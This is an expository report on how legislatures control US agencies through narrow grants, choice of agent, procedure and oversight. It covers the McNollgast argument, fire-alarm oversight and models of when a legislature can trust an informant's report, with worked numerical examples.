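# Procedures and oversight as substitutes for narrow grants of discretion

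## Why principals grant discretion, and four ways to keep it in check

A principal delegates by handing a decision to an agent, who makes it on the principal's behalf. Patients delegate to doctors, parents to schools, and legislatures to government agencies. The agent's discretion is the range of choices the agent may make within the terms of the delegation. A principal can make a narrow grant, which keeps that range small, for instance with a detailed statute or a short list of allowed actions. Or the principal can leave the range wide and steer the agent by other means. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how far those other means can substitute for a narrow grant, focusing mostly on US federal agencies.

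A patient who cannot read a scan delegates the decision, telling the doctor to do what is best instead of ordering a particular treatment. Because she earns more by operating, the doctor may then recommend an operation that the patient would refuse if he knew everything she knows. Political scientists call this drift, meaning that the outcome moves away from what the principal wanted because the agent wants something else. The doctor may also want exactly what the patient wants and still skim his notes. That is slack, an outcome worse than it could be because the agent puts in too little effort. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, distinguish the two and warn that other writers use "drift" for both. The difference matters because a demanding reviewer can make a lazy agent work harder without changing the goals of an agent who wants something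 different from the principal.

In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins defines "agency loss" as any choice by the agent that is less than the best from the principal's point of view. He counts the agent's pay and the principal's time spent on supervision separately, as agency costs. In his account, agency loss occurs when the agent can act without asking first, has interests that conflict with the principal's, and faces no effective check from the principal.

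### Why a legislature delegates

To make a US statute, both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Congress doesn't have time to do this for every pollutant and every new drug, which is the most obvious reason to delegate such decisions.

Principals also grant discretion because they lack expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives agencies' technical expertise as perhaps the most important reason. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) separates three things that an agency may know better than a legislator: the state of the world (whether regulation is necessary), the available means (such as price controls or tradable permits) and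 the effort needed to carry out a policy.

Facts also change after a statute passes, and some come to light only once a policy is in force. Gersen's example is a mandate for automatic seat belts, which may save lives, but owners may disconnect the belts, and drivers who feel safer may drive more aggressively. An agency can revise its requirements as it learns, whereas a legislature that wrote them into a statute must pass another one. Fixed requirements do have the advantage of being predictable. In Montagnes and Wolton's model in *Rule versus Discretion*, firms hold back investment when they cannot foresee what regulators will demand, and a principal sometimes does better with a fixed requirement than with an unbiased agent.

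Politicians may also delegate to escape blame. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, describes an older view that members of Congress simply give power away because they care so much about re-election and so little about policy. He objects that members keep trying to influence agencies and that agencies frequently respond.

### The four controls, in one case

In 1988 Congress delegated the choice of which military bases to close, a decision its members cared about intensely. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) opens with this story. Closures promised to save $2 billion to $5 billion a year, but a member whose district stood to lose a base could rally others against any list that Congress wrote itself. Leaving the list to the Defense Department risked drift, since Democrats held the majority in Congress and a Republican administration ran the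 department. (Two years later Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, proposed closures in which over 99 percent of the lost jobs would have been in Democratic districts.) So Congress set up an independent commission, in effect a temporary agency, and applied all four of the usual controls to it.

Congress limited the commission's discretion by letting it recommend a closure only if the expected savings would exceed the costs within six years. Some grants are much narrower. In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, which left officials almost nothing to decide. Others are much wider. In the 1970 Clean Air Act, Congress required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to settle what "best" meant. In formal models, a narrow grant limits the set of policies the agent can choose, and *Discretion Rather than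 Rules* (Gailmard 2009) shows that the best limit of this kind is a single unbroken interval, such as "any standard between 5 and 10". The agent then cannot act on what it knows when the best policy lies outside the interval. Legislators have more reason to accept this drawback as their aims and the agency's diverge, which is part of the explanation *Deliberate Discretion?* (Huber and Shipan 2002) gives for why some statutes are long and exact and others vague. Legislators can also narrow a grant for private purposes. Congress added the six-year condition at the request of Herbert Bateman, a representative from Virginia, to save Fort Monroe, where the site still held unexploded Confederate shells and the clean-up costs would have exceeded the savings for at least twenty-five years.

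Congress also influenced who would decide. The defense secretary chose the twelve commissioners in consultation with Congress, and at most half of the staff could be former Defense Department employees. Choosing the agent is a form of control because an agent who shares the principal's goals needs little other restraint. According to the "ally principle," a principal will pick the agent whose views are closest to its own. A related claim is that the principal will give a close ally more discretion. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, finds that the ally principle holds in models with a single agent but fails in models that treat an agency as many people with differing views.

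Congress has only an indirect say over most agents because the president nominates agency heads. According to Postell, when the president's party did not control Congress, Congress tended to work around this by giving authority to officials whom the president could not dismiss at will. The Supreme Court largely ended this option on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the president remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, though the Court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence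 in a companion decision.

A principal can also prescribe how the agent must decide while leaving the decision itself open. It can specify whom the agent must hear, what the agent must study and who must prove what. In 1976, for example, Congress required a full environmental impact statement before any military base could be closed. The requirement did not forbid closures, but it stopped them for a dozen years. In 1988 Congress exempted the commission's recommendations from the requirement, kept it for the closures themselves, and gave opponents only sixty days to challenge a statement in court. Effects like this underlie the argument McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made in 1987 that procedures can settle much of policy in advance.

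Finally, a principal can look at what the agent has done and reverse it, reward it or punish it. The defense secretary had fifteen days to accept or reject the commission's whole list, and Congress then had forty-five working days to pass a resolution against it. Neither could amend it. The commission named 86 bases to close and 54 to realign, and the House voted overwhelmingly against blocking the list. Such checks can work without anyone using them, because an agent who expects a reversal may avoid the choice that would provoke it. (This makes them awkward to study: a principal who never punishes may have excellent control or none.)

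Checks applied after an agency acts are weaker where the principal cannot reverse or judge the decision. Congress normally needs a new statute to overturn an agency's decision, so, as McCubbins points out, an agency can avoid being overturned by pleasing one chamber or the president. A legislature that lacks the expertise to make a decision may also be unable to assess it afterwards. Gersen notes that a bad result may come from an honest mistake, which Congress would rather not punish, or from shirking or deliberate departure, which it would. These checks also depend on how the principal learns of problems, whether through its own patrols or through alarms that outsiders raise.

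A narrow grant, the choice of agent and a prescribed procedure are ex ante controls because they apply before the agent decides. A check after the decision is an ex post control.

### How a US agency makes a rule

Most federal agencies belong to the executive branch, which the president heads, and they get their powers from statutes that Congress passes. A statute may authorize an agency to make rules, also called regulations. A valid rule made under that authority binds the public and the courts as a statute does, but the agency may not go beyond what the statute allows.

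The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure, which lawyers call notice and comment. The usual sequence, which follows ATF's *Federal Rulemaking Process*, an outline by the federal firearms bureau, is:

1. The agency drafts a proposed rule.
2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews the draft if the rule is significant.
3. The agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, with the legal authority for the rule and its terms or subject.
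4. Anyone interested may send comments, typically for at least 30 days.
5. The agency reviews the comments and may change the draft.
6. OIRA reviews the final draft.
7. The agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose and with answers to the comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

These steps do not apply to some decisions, including guidance documents, military and foreign affairs matters, and cases in which notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

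President Reagan established OIRA's review in 1981, and a 1993 order from President Clinton still governs it, with amendments. According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA looks at whether a rule fits the president's policy and at the quality of the cost-benefit analysis that agencies must supply for economically significant rules. OIRA has no formal veto, but Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson write that in practice it can delay a rule indefinitely.

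People harmed by a rule can usually sue. A court may strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. From *Chevron* in 1984 until *Loper Bright* in 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts and OIRA can block a rule but cannot write one. Congress can do both, and it has a fast-track procedure for resolutions that overturn new rules. It can also deny an agency the money to carry out a rule.

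### What it means for a control to substitute

A control substitutes for a narrow grant of discretion if it lets the principal grant wider discretion without being worse off than under the narrow grant.

Suppose that the best limit on a pollutant, from the legislature's point of view, will turn out to be either 4 or 8 units, with equal chances, and that only the agency will find out which. If the legislature writes 6 into the statute, it misses by 2 every time. If it lets the agency choose, the agency will use what it learns, but it also prefers a limit 3 units stricter than the legislature does, so the result misses by 3. The legislature keeps the narrow grant. Now add a procedure that shrinks the agency's departure from 3 units to 1, at a cost in delay that the legislature values at half a unit. The total loss is 1.5, less than 2, and the procedure substitutes for the narrow grant. If the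 delay costs 1.5 units, the total is 2.5 and the procedure does not substitute, although its effect on the agency is just as large. In general, with *L* for the loss from a bad policy and *k* for the cost of the control, the test is

*L*(wide grant with the control) + *k* ≤ *L*(narrow grant).

An agency whose preferences differed from the legislature's by only 1 unit would pass this test without any controls. The wide grant of discretion would be safe because the agency and the legislature want similar things, not because of any added procedure.

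Gersen uses "substitution effect" slightly differently, for the trade-off between all restrictions set beforehand, including procedures, and control after the fact. This report instead treats procedures and later checks together as substitutes for a narrow grant. The definition also covers only the principal's interests. A procedure can benefit a legislature while harming the public, and one that protects the enacting Congress's bargain may frustrate a later Congress with other aims.

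### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Verbal arguments, mostly by lawyers and political scientists, identify a mechanism by explaining who would learn what and who could then object. They seldom establish how strong the mechanism is. Gersen makes this complaint about the literature on procedure, where writers often treat evidence that procedures affect policy as evidence that they give Congress predictable control. Formal models specify each player's aims, knowledge and possible moves, and derive what each player would do. A model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and show at what point the conclusion reverses. The assumptions need other support. A central one concerns what agencies try to maximize, and Gersen reports a consensus that nobody knows what that is.

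Case histories such as the base closings preserve the order of events and some of the motives, but they may not be typical, particularly when an author has picked the case to illustrate a theory. Statistics on many laws or agencies are better evidence of what is typical, but legislators choose controls with a particular agency in mind. If Congress gives wide discretion and light procedures to the agencies it trusts, a comparison of results will mix the effect of the procedures with the effect of the trust. Gersen cites Huber and Shipan's finding that state legislatures with a veto over agency decisions seem to write less detailed statutes. That fits the idea that oversight substitutes for narrow grants, but it shows only what legislators chose, and they may have chosen badly.

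In a controlled experiment, the researcher randomly assigns who faces an inspection or audit, so trust and other prior differences don't bias the comparison. However, the settings are usually smaller and simpler than a federal agency. Tests of AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) allow even closer control, because testers can run the same task many times, with and without a reviewer, and keep a complete record. But the results cover only the tasks the testers thought of. Reports of incidents outside the laboratory include events that testers didn't anticipate, but only if somebody noticed them.

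## The argument that procedures settle policy in advance

Lawyers usually defend administrative procedure as fair and as a way to get better rules, since the agency can learn from the objections of the people a rule affects. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed a political explanation in 1987. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a set of student notes on their article, quotes the hypothesis that much of administrative law exists "for the purpose of helping elected politicians retain control of policymaking". They argued that an agency bound by such procedures will tend to make decisions that the politicians behind the statute would like, even if those politicians never monitor it, because affected groups and the courts do much of the enforcing.

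*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) argues that if a legislature instead waits until an agency does something it dislikes, it often can't reverse the decision. Politicians sometimes miss what agencies do, but the main problem is that even a Congress that sees everything may be unable to restore the policy it agreed on.

### Why Congress often cannot undo what an agency has done

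The 1989 article begins with a three-member legislature that chooses a policy on a plane. One dimension could be how much pollution firms must cut, and the other how far the rules favour existing factories over new ones. Each member has an ideal point, the policy that member likes best, and is worse off the farther policy is from it. Only member C, who acts as a one-person committee, can propose a change. Members 1 and 2 can only vote for C's proposal or for the status quo, the policy that stays in force if nobody acts. A proposal needs two of the three votes to pass.

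The paper presents this example without numbers, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose C's ideal point is (0, 0), member 1's is (10, 0), member 2's is (6, 8), and the status quo is (10, 8). Member 1 is 8 units from the status quo and will vote for any policy no farther away than that, so C can propose (2, 0), which is 2 units from C's ideal point. Member 2 is 4 units from the status quo, so winning that vote would force C to accept a policy 6 units away. C therefore proposes (2, 0), and it passes with member 1's vote.

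The agency, however, carries out (6, 2), which becomes the new status quo. Members 1 and 2 both prefer it to the original policy, (2, 0), so C cannot restore that policy. The best policy C can pass with member 2's vote is 4 units from C's ideal point, compared with 5.5 units with member 1's vote. C and member 2 therefore pass (2.4, 3.2).

| Policy | Distance from C | Distance from member 1 | Distance from member 2 |
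|---|---|---|---|
| Original status quo (10, 8) | 12.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Bill passed by C and member 1 (2, 0) | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| What the agency does (6, 2) | 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Bill passed by C and member 2 (2.4, 3.2) | 4.0 | 8.2 | 6.0 |

C and member 1, who struck the original bargain, both end up worse off than they would have been under it, even though no one's preferences changed and everyone could see exactly what the agency did.

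Member 2 gains in this case, but McCubbins and colleagues argue that member 2 would still want to restrain the agency, because a departure in some other direction would hurt member 2. If legislators dislike uncertainty, all three will prefer to prevent departures. They think legislators behave this way if voters punish unpredictable policy or if re-election is nearly certain. The argument is weaker for a legislator who has good reason to expect the agency to favor her position.

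The example also assumes votes without amendments, which are uncommon in the House and almost unknown in the Senate, though the authors say that looser rules give similar results. They also assume that the agency and the politicians interact only once. In a footnote they concede that more complicated patterns can arise when the relationship continues, as it does between Congress and any real agency. A legislature in a continuing relationship, unlike C, can threaten to cut the agency's budget the next year.

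### The range in which an agency is safe

In the US system, a bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. The argument leaves out veto overrides and treats each chamber as if it had a single ideal point. Suppose the only question is how strict a standard should be, and the House's ideal point is 3, the Senate's 5 and the president's 9. There is no standard yet, which counts as 0. All three prefer 5 to 0, and they enact a programme meant to produce 5.

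If the agency then sets the standard at 8, the House and the Senate will want to return it to 5, but the president will veto the change because 8 is only one unit from his ideal point of 9. The agency can choose anything from 3 to 9 without being overridden by a new statute, because any move within that range takes policy farther from what either the House or the president wants. If the agency goes all the way to 12, all three will want a correction, but the president will accept nothing below 6, which is as far from 9 as 12 is, so they still cannot return to 5.

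With two dimensions, the safe range becomes a triangle with the three ideal points at its corners. Any change to a policy inside the triangle makes at least one of the three veto holders worse off, and that one will block it. If the agency sets policy outside the triangle, the three can agree on a correction, but its terms depend on where the agency has put policy, so the result will rarely match the original bargain.

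The triangle also gives politicians a reason to distrust one another. After the statute passes, each of the three would like to persuade the agency to move toward their own corner, knowing that the other two cannot reverse the move. If all three try, their efforts largely cancel out, and the agency gets to choose which of them to please. McCubbins and colleagues therefore treat procedure as an agreement among politicians to limit their own later meddling as well as the agency's discretion. The president starts with an advantage because he can dismiss agency heads and issue orders without asking the chambers, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since enlarged that advantage. For this reason, McCubbins and colleagues expected Congress to care more about procedure than presidents do.

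### When a specific statute is better

These examples show that relying on later correction is risky, but they don't show that procedure is as good as a narrow grant, and the authors don't claim that it is. They write that if politicians can say clearly what outcome they want, "the best solution is legislative specificity", meaning a statute that spells out exactly what the agency must achieve and how. For example, if the statute sets the standard at 5, the agency cannot choose 8.

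Procedures are meant for cases where politicians cannot write the outcome into law because it depends on technical information they lack or on knowledge that keeps changing. In the earlier example, where only the agency would learn whether a pollution limit should be 4 or 8, the legislature may do better to leave the number open and design a procedure that steers the agency toward the number the legislature would choose if it knew the facts.

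The argument assumes that the legislature would have chosen a particular policy. But statutes can also be vague because their supporters could not agree. *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (Asimow 1994) raises this possibility ("McNollgast" is the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast). If the coalition used vague language to hide a disagreement and left the agency to settle it, a procedure cannot keep the agency faithful to the coalition's bargain, because the coalition never made one on that point.

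### How procedure steers an agency

According to McCubbins and colleagues, procedure works partly by deciding whose information an agency depends on. The clearest case is the burden of proof. When they wrote, US law required a drug company to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it, but for most chemicals the government had to prove danger before it could keep a product off the market. If studies of a substance were inconclusive, it would stay off the market as a drug but stay on sale as an industrial chemical, even if the same officials read the same studies. Congress has therefore settled the result without knowing anything about the substance, favouring patients in one case and chemical companies in the other.

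Budgets and the standard of court review influence policy more subtly. An agency that can pay for its own studies and help poorly organised groups take part does not have to rely on what industry tells it. It also needs less evidence on record if judges will uphold any decision that is not arbitrary. An agency with a small budget that must satisfy a demanding court will lean on whoever can supply data and lawyers, usually the best-organised interests. Legislators who want to favour a diffuse group, such as people who breathe polluted air, should therefore give the agency money and a lenient standard of review, while those who want to favour the regulated firms should do the opposite.

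Procedure also slows an agency down and forces it to reveal its plans. The article's example is formal rulemaking, which some statutes require and which is more demanding than notice and comment. The agency must announce that it is considering a change and ask for views, and often it must publish a provisional rule and ask again. It must then hold a hearing at which interested people may testify and cross-examine witnesses, and compile a record that supports its finding and explains why it rejected the alternatives. For McCubbins and colleagues, the purpose of this delay, which many reformers have treated as a defect, is to let politicians hear from their constituents while the old policy is still in force. Officials can't easily use the time to build support for a new policy, because courts readily overturn a decision that an agency made before it weighed the evidence.

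Early warning does not by itself remove the veto problem, though. Suppose the agency in the earlier example announces a plan to move the standard from 5 to 8. The president already has a reason to veto any bill that would stop it. The authors reply that the coalition can agree to block departures in general, before anyone knows whom a particular departure would help. Congress can do this with little effort through riders, clauses in spending bills that forbid an agency to spend money on a particular case or investigation. Spending bills cover many programmes at once, so a politician who would gain from one departure may give it up in exchange for protection against several others. This is plausible, but the authors describe the exchange only in words, whereas they use two geometric examples to show that correction can fail. Their theory also leaves open the factual question of whether procedure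 moves policy far enough to make up for its drawbacks.

### Mirroring, deck-stacking and autopilot

The theory leads to three predictions about the procedures that legislators will write. First, an agency's procedures will mirror the politics of the moment when the statute passed, giving a role to each interest that took an active part in the debate. Second, legislators will engage in deck-stacking, meaning they will write procedures that give the groups the coalition favoured more influence than other affected groups. Third, policy will run on autopilot, so that when the favoured groups' wishes change, the agency's decisions will change with them without a new statute.

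Suppose a clean-air law passes after a fight between environmental groups and electricity companies. The law mirrors that fight if it lets both sides comment and sue. It stacks the deck in favor of the environmental groups if it also requires the companies to prove that a new plant is harmless and pays for the groups' experts. If those groups later worry less about soot and more about mercury, they will send the agency different studies and bring different lawsuits, and the agency's priorities will shift. The legislators will have influenced mercury policy without choosing it, by deciding who would have the most say.

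Legislators can build in the same kind of advantage through an agency's structure. *The Economics and Politics of Administrative Law and Procedures* (Spiller and Ferejohn, 1992) describes how Jonathan Macey extended the argument to the question of why some agencies regulate one industry and others regulate many. He conjectured that if a single interest group dominates the writing of the law, Congress will create an agency that serves only that group. An agency that deals with several industries hears from rivals with conflicting demands.

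Under the autopilot prediction, policy may move a long way from where it began without troubling the politicians, provided it follows what their constituents want. The coalition fears changes that hurt the people its members represent. If a favoured group loses interest and stops taking part, its representatives are unlikely to mind what the agency does next.

Standard notice and comment fits these predictions badly. Asimow points out that it gives opponents of the original statute the same right to take part as supporters. It therefore tends to help whoever is best organised when the agency proposes a rule, and those may be the groups that lost in Congress. One test, the Medicare payment study *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, similarly found the agency more responsive to doctors who expected cuts than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. Asimow accepts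 that deck-stacking explains some of the extra requirements that Congress adds in particular statutes. The theory explains those special procedures better than it explains the default that applies to every agency.

### Later legislatures, unwilling courts and procedures written by opponents

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle objected in 1989 that the agency is only one threat to the politicians who pass a statute. An election may bring in others who want something else, and they may move policy away from the original bargain. Horn and Shepsle called this coalitional drift. Protecting against one threat tends to increase exposure to the other. An agency that must respond closely to the politicians in office will also respond to their successors. If Congress insulates the agency from politics, later politicians will find it harder to redirect, but so will the coalition that created it.

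Procedures that give warning may not protect the original policy once the House's preferences change. Suppose the House's ideal point moves from 3 to 8 after an election, and the agency then announces a plan to raise the standard from 5 to 8. The House will welcome the change. As Asimow puts it, the legislature that answers a complaint may douse the fire, feed it or ignore it, according to who holds power at the time. The burden of proof is more durable, because a company that must prove its product safe has to keep doing so after an election, until the House, the Senate and the president agree on a new statute. Horn and Shepsle's objection therefore applies more strongly to delay than to rules about proof and participation, although a new president can still appoint officials who judge the proof differently.

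In 1991 Jeffrey Hill and James Brazier questioned how much procedures can do without the courts. An agency that skips a required step or ignores the evidence faces consequences only if a judge is willing to overturn its decision. Judges have their own views, and the doctrines they use do not reliably favour the enacting coalition. According to Asimow, Hill and Brazier noted that generous rules on who may sue and close scrutiny of an agency's reasons help a programme's opponents as readily as its supporters. Agencies may also be able to make their decisions harder for courts to review. In the models in Tiller and Spiller's *Strategic Instruments*, agencies choose between making a general rule and deciding individual cases partly based on which is harder to review.

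The 1989 article by McCubbins and colleagues concedes that courts, like agencies, can depart from the bargain, and that the same safe triangle of outcomes protects both from reversal. A court decision that Congress could not undo is central to its history of air pollution law. The article adds that statutes and procedures can constrain lower courts to some extent but the Supreme Court very little. It does not explain why judges who are free to depart from the coalition's wishes would faithfully enforce the coalition's procedures. The argument is safer for procedures that take little judgment to enforce. It takes little judgment to see that a company is selling a drug without approval, but much more to decide whether an agency took a group's evidence seriously.

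Terry Moe objected, also in 1989, that a programme's opponents help write the agency's procedures. Under the separation of powers, they often have enough votes to demand concessions. Moe argued that because they do not want the agency to succeed, they use this leverage to burden it with cumbersome procedures and fragmented authority. Asimow suspects the same of many special rulemaking procedures, which he calls "bones thrown to losers in the legislative process". The losers hope that the work will be so onerous that the agency does very little. The long hearings and thick records would look like those McCubbins, Noll and Weingast describe, but they would keep the agency from carrying out the bargain.

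A defender can reply that the opponents' demands are part of the bargain. If a bill could not have passed without their votes, the coalition as a whole agreed to an agency that moves slowly. This answers Moe, but if every procedure counts as faithful to some bargain, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. The reply also changes what it means for procedure to substitute for a narrow grant. The test set out earlier subtracts the harm done by delay from the benefit of control. Supporters of the programme would count two years of hearings as a harm and opponents would count them as a benefit, so the same procedure can pass the test for some members of the coalition and fail it for others.

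In *The Political Economy of Law* (2005), McNollgast still agrees with scholars who hold that elected officials design agencies that generally serve their objectives, but now describes an agency's discretion as conditional. Whether its decisions closely follow the wishes of Congress or the president depends on the incentives that legislators face. The claim therefore allows for exceptions where courts are weak or coalitions are hostile.

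Asimow had a more practical worry, that somebody would use the theory as a guide to drafting. An enthusiast might add compulsory consultation with advisory panels, further impact statements, repeated rounds of comment, a duty to answer every comment in detail and subsidies for favoured participants. Each addition would give someone a better chance to protest before a rule took effect, but it would also take staff time and delay the rules Congress wanted along with the ones it didn't. Asimow urged reformers not to add such procedures, because he thought notice and comment already struck a reasonable balance between accuracy, cost and fairness.

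## Police patrols, fire alarms and when a report can be believed

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast expected favoured groups to keep an agency close to the original bargain. To do so, the groups have to complain when the agency strays, and politicians have to be able to trust the complaints. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz had set out the idea of relying on complaints three years earlier, in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They were replying to critics who thought Congress had stopped supervising the agencies it created, and argued that it had merely chosen a form of supervision the critics did not notice.

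### Why legislators might wait for complaints

In police-patrol oversight, Congress on its own initiative examines a sample of an agency's actions for violations. A committee might pull a hundred permits and check each one. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let outsiders find out what an agency is doing and object to it. Congress then looks into a decision only after somebody has objected. Notice and comment is part of such a system, because it tells people about a proposed rule that would affect them while they can still protest.

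McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators would usually prefer fire alarms. Alarms take less work, since the people who complain do the searching, and they bring more credit. A legislator who gets a farmer's wrongly refused permit reversed has at least one grateful constituent, but no voter will thank her for spending a week reading a hundred permits and finding ninety-five of them harmless. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) likewise describe committees and their chairs using oversight to look good to interest groups and voters, often when they respond to alarms.

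The last reason is that alarms may detect violations better. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, statutes often state their goals so vaguely that an inspector can't tell whether an agency has violated them. Under the "best available control technology" standard in the Clean Air Act, a committee's staff could read every permit and still not know which ones fell short of what Congress wanted, while a town downwind of a plant may have a clear opinion. If this is right, complaints later supply some of the detail that Congress left out of the statute, as a substitute for a narrow grant must. But it also means that, in practice, something counts as a violation only if it bothers someone who is able to object.

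Whether Congress really made this choice is hard to observe. MacDonald and McGrath reject the view that committees are unwilling to monitor agencies. Kamarck, in *A Congressional Oversight Office*, argues that polarisation has largely stopped Congress from carrying out routine patrols, and that it risks losing power to the executive branch as a result. Counts of hearings can't fully settle the question, because Congress would hold few patrol-style hearings whether it trusted its alarms or had stopped caring.

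The argument also depends on several assumptions. Somebody outside the agency must notice the harm, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. As Hall and Miler (2008) read them, McCubbins and Schwartz take for granted that people with a grievance will sound the alarm. Legislators must then act on the complaint, and Hall and Miler point out that political scientists know much less about this step than about the procedures that precede it. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, finds from 13 million public comments on proposed rules that members of Congress respond selectively. Finally, the complaint must be true, or legislators must be able to tell when it isn't.

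### How a legislature can learn from someone who might lie

Ten years later, Arthur Lupia and McCubbins (1994) took up the question of whether such reports are true. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* starts from the three ways a legislator can learn what an agency's decision will lead to. She can inspect the decision herself, ask the agency, or ask an informed third party. Inspection uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. The agency and the third party already have the information, but either may gain by misleading her.

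In their model, policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. An agency proposes a policy to replace the status quo. The legislature knows where the status quo is but not where the proposal is. An interest group knows where the proposal is and tells the legislature either that the proposal is better for the legislature than the status quo or that it is not. The group may lie, but there is some chance that an independent check then exposes the truth, in which case a lying group is penalized. The legislature can also spend resources to inspect the proposal. Finally, it accepts the proposal or keeps the status quo.

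The article ends with a numerical example, recast here as a choice of air pollution limit. On a scale from 0 (no limit) to 1 (the strictest possible limit), the existing limit is 0.2 and the legislature's ideal is 0.5. The legislature's loss is the distance between the final policy and 0.5, so it gains from any proposal between 0.2 and 0.8. The agency wants a looser limit, 0.1, but the legislature doesn't know this and regards every limit from 0 to 1 as an equally likely proposal.

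With nobody to ask, the legislature expects a proposal to lie 0.25 from its ideal point on average. The existing limit is 0.3 away, so the legislature accepts. The agency proposes 0.1, and the legislature ends up 0.4 away, worse off than if it had refused, even though accepting was the best decision given what it knew.

Now suppose an interest group that claims to speak for households comments on the proposal. The legislature thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the group does speak for households and wants 0.5, and a 20 percent chance that power companies are paying for it and it wants 0.1. A group that wants 0.5 has no reason to lie. A group that wants 0.1 will praise any proposal below 0.2 and condemn any between 0.2 and 0.8, because it dislikes those and the legislature would like them. Above 0.8, both the group and the legislature would rather keep the existing limit, so the group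 will truthfully say the proposal is worse.

Across all possible proposals, the legislature will hear "better" 52 times in a hundred, and the message will be true 48 of those times. Proposals called "better" lie on average 0.17 from the legislature's ideal point, well under 0.3, so the legislature should accept them. Proposals called "worse" lie on average 0.34 away, so it should refuse them. It therefore follows the group's advice. But if the group is in fact the one paid by the power companies, the agency proposes 0.1, the group endorses it and the legislature accepts. Lupia and McCubbins reach the same result in a version where making a proposal also costs the agency something.

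Listening to the group was still a reasonable policy. Averaged over all possible proposals, the legislature ends up 0.232 from its ideal point if it follows the group and 0.25 if it accepts everything. The advantage disappears once the chance that the group is honest falls to about 64 percent. Below that, a report of "worse" is too weak a reason to refuse a proposal, so the legislature would accept whatever the agency sent.

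With a different status quo, delegation may be worthwhile only if the legislature can follow the same group. If the existing limit were 0.3, keeping it would give the legislature a loss of only 0.2, less than the 0.25 it expects from accepting every proposal. Without an informant, it would then refuse every change, which amounts to giving the agency no discretion. If it can follow the group, which is honest four times out of five, its average loss falls to 0.177. In this case the alarm does substitute for a narrow grant, as long as running it adds less than 0.023 to the loss, which is a small margin.

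### Penalties, costly acts and checks

Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that let a legislature learn from a third party: the two probably want the same thing, lying carries a penalty, an informed party has taken a costly action that the legislature can see, or someone may check what the third party says. With a few extreme exceptions, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but a legislature learns nothing if all four are missing.

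Suppose a penalty for lying means that the group paid by the power companies expects to lose 0.1 if it lies, for example because it has a 5 percent chance of being caught and losing 2. The most it can gain by falsely praising a proposal is also 0.1, when the proposal is exactly at the group's ideal point. Lupia and McCubbins assume that people don't lie merely to break even, so the group truthfully reports "worse". The legislature then keeps the existing limit and ends up 0.3 from its own ideal point instead of 0.4.

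Lupia and McCubbins stop there, but the same penalty deters the opposite lie much less. If the agency proposes 0.5, exactly what the legislature wants, the group loses 0.3 when the proposal passes, so it will risk a penalty of 0.1 to call the proposal "worse". The legislature can now fully trust a report of "better" but not one of "worse", and its average loss over all possible proposals falls only slightly.

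| What the legislature does | Average distance from its ideal point |
|---|---|
| Keeps the existing limit of 0.2 | 0.300 |
| Accepts every proposal | 0.250 |
| Follows a group that is 80 percent likely to be honest | 0.232 |
| Follows the same group, which expects to lose 0.1 by lying | 0.227 |
| Inspects every proposal, before the cost of inspecting | 0.210 |

Penalties for lying can be informal. Members of Congress have little time and thousands of groups want some of it, so a lobbyist who misleads a member may not get another meeting. But the expected penalty is the chance that someone catches the lie, times the chance of punishment, times the size of the punishment, so the threat does not deter lying if any of the three is zero. Lupia and McCubbins think catching the lie is the hardest part.

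A costly action shows that someone cares a lot about a change, but not whether the change is good for anyone else. If making a proposal costs the agency 0.05, the legislature can infer that the proposal is more than 0.05 away from the existing limit, since a smaller change would not be worth the cost. In the example this hardly helps, because the expected distance falls only from 0.25 to 0.244 and the legislature still accepts 0.1. If the cost rises to 0.1, the agency that wants 0.1 gives up, but so does an agency that wants 0.3, whose proposal the legislature would have welcomed.

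US law imposes many such burdens. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency must set out how to test a chemical before it can write a rule restricting it, so each rule is a sign that the agency thought the chemical worth two rounds of work. Complainants face burdens too, since someone who wants to sue an agency must normally show a concrete injury. But the courts read the Administrative Procedure Act generously, and environmental statutes let people sue over general environmental quality or the fate of an endangered species. Lupia and McCubbins count this as making it easier to sound an alarm. By their logic, it also makes each alarm a little less informative, because people will sue over smaller grievances.

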